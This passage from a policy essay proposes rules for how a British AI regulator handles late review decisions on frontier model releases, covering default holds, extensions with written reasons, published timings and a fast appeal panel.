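If the developer keeps the weights secure and can withdraw the model everywhere in Britain, the hold should lapse at the deadline and the regulator should keep its power to restrict the model. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the hold should continue, and the developer should have an immediate right to a fast appeal. A developer that launches a model online and later decides to publish its weights should have to file again, because the regulator would have assumed in the first review that the developer could withdraw the model.

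This rule would sometimes be wrong. An online model that helped someone make a virus could do permanent harm within a week, even though the developer could switch it off in minutes. The regulator so needs a power to extend the hold if early tests find a specific danger of that kind. It should have to give the developer written reasons before the deadline, so that it could not use the power only because it was behind schedule.

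### Making late decisions rare

A good default matters less if the regulator normally finishes on time, which depends first on money. The medicines regulator cleared its 2023 backlog mainly by adding staff, but the American drug studies suggest that a deadline can lead to worse decisions even when fees pay for more reviewers. An AI regulator should have enough testers to handle several large releases in the same month, because developers often launch within days of each other. It also needs a separate budget for monitoring, because a rush of new filings could otherwise use up the money.

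The law can set different kinds of time limit for different tasks. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* describes options in American law ranging from a general duty to act within a reasonable time, to non-binding time frames, to hard deadlines. A hard deadline suits accepting a filing and deciding on a release. A published target might be enough to stop managers from neglecting monitoring.

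Published timings should run from the day the developer first submits its papers. They should show how long acceptance took, how many days did not count towards the time limit and why, and how long the slowest cases lasted, since a median may not reveal them. The draft of *The Provision of Services (Amendment and Transitional Provision) Regulations 2026* published in March would let applicants ask for an update at any time and would require the authority to reply without undue delay. One respondent to the consultation objected that replying would take up staff time, and suggested limiting updates to applications past the published timeframe. An AI regulator would have so few frontier models to review at once that it could easily give a weekly update on each.

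Under the same draft, an applicant can add to an incomplete application only on the matters the authority has identified. If an AI law also barred the regulator from adding new demands after its first list, officials would find it much harder to gain time by calling an application incomplete.

The regulator should give written reasons for every extension before the original period ends. *The Provision of Services Regulations 2009* have always required reasons by then, and the 2026 draft would also require the notice to be in writing. For a frontier model, the reasons should name the unfinished test, explain why it matters to the decision and give a date for completing it, rather than just citing "further analysis". The regulator could immediately publish the length of the extension and a general reason, but withhold details that might help an attacker until the developer had fixed the flaw.

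Finally, a developer needs a quicker way to complain than an ordinary court case. The Department for Business and Trade consulted on a complaints system for authorities that break the general rules on service licences. The one service provider that responded was strongly in favour because it had previously had to take legal action. Only one of the seven authorities agreed, and the government dropped the idea because it concluded that the system would not be effective in practice.

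A narrower appeal might work better for AI models, because there would be few cases and all would raise similar questions. A judge sitting with a technical expert could have five working days to decide whether a filing was complete, whether a pause was justified or whether the regulator had good reasons for an extension. The panel could order the regulator to restart the clock or decide by a set date. It should not approve a model itself unless it has enough test results to judge the risk.
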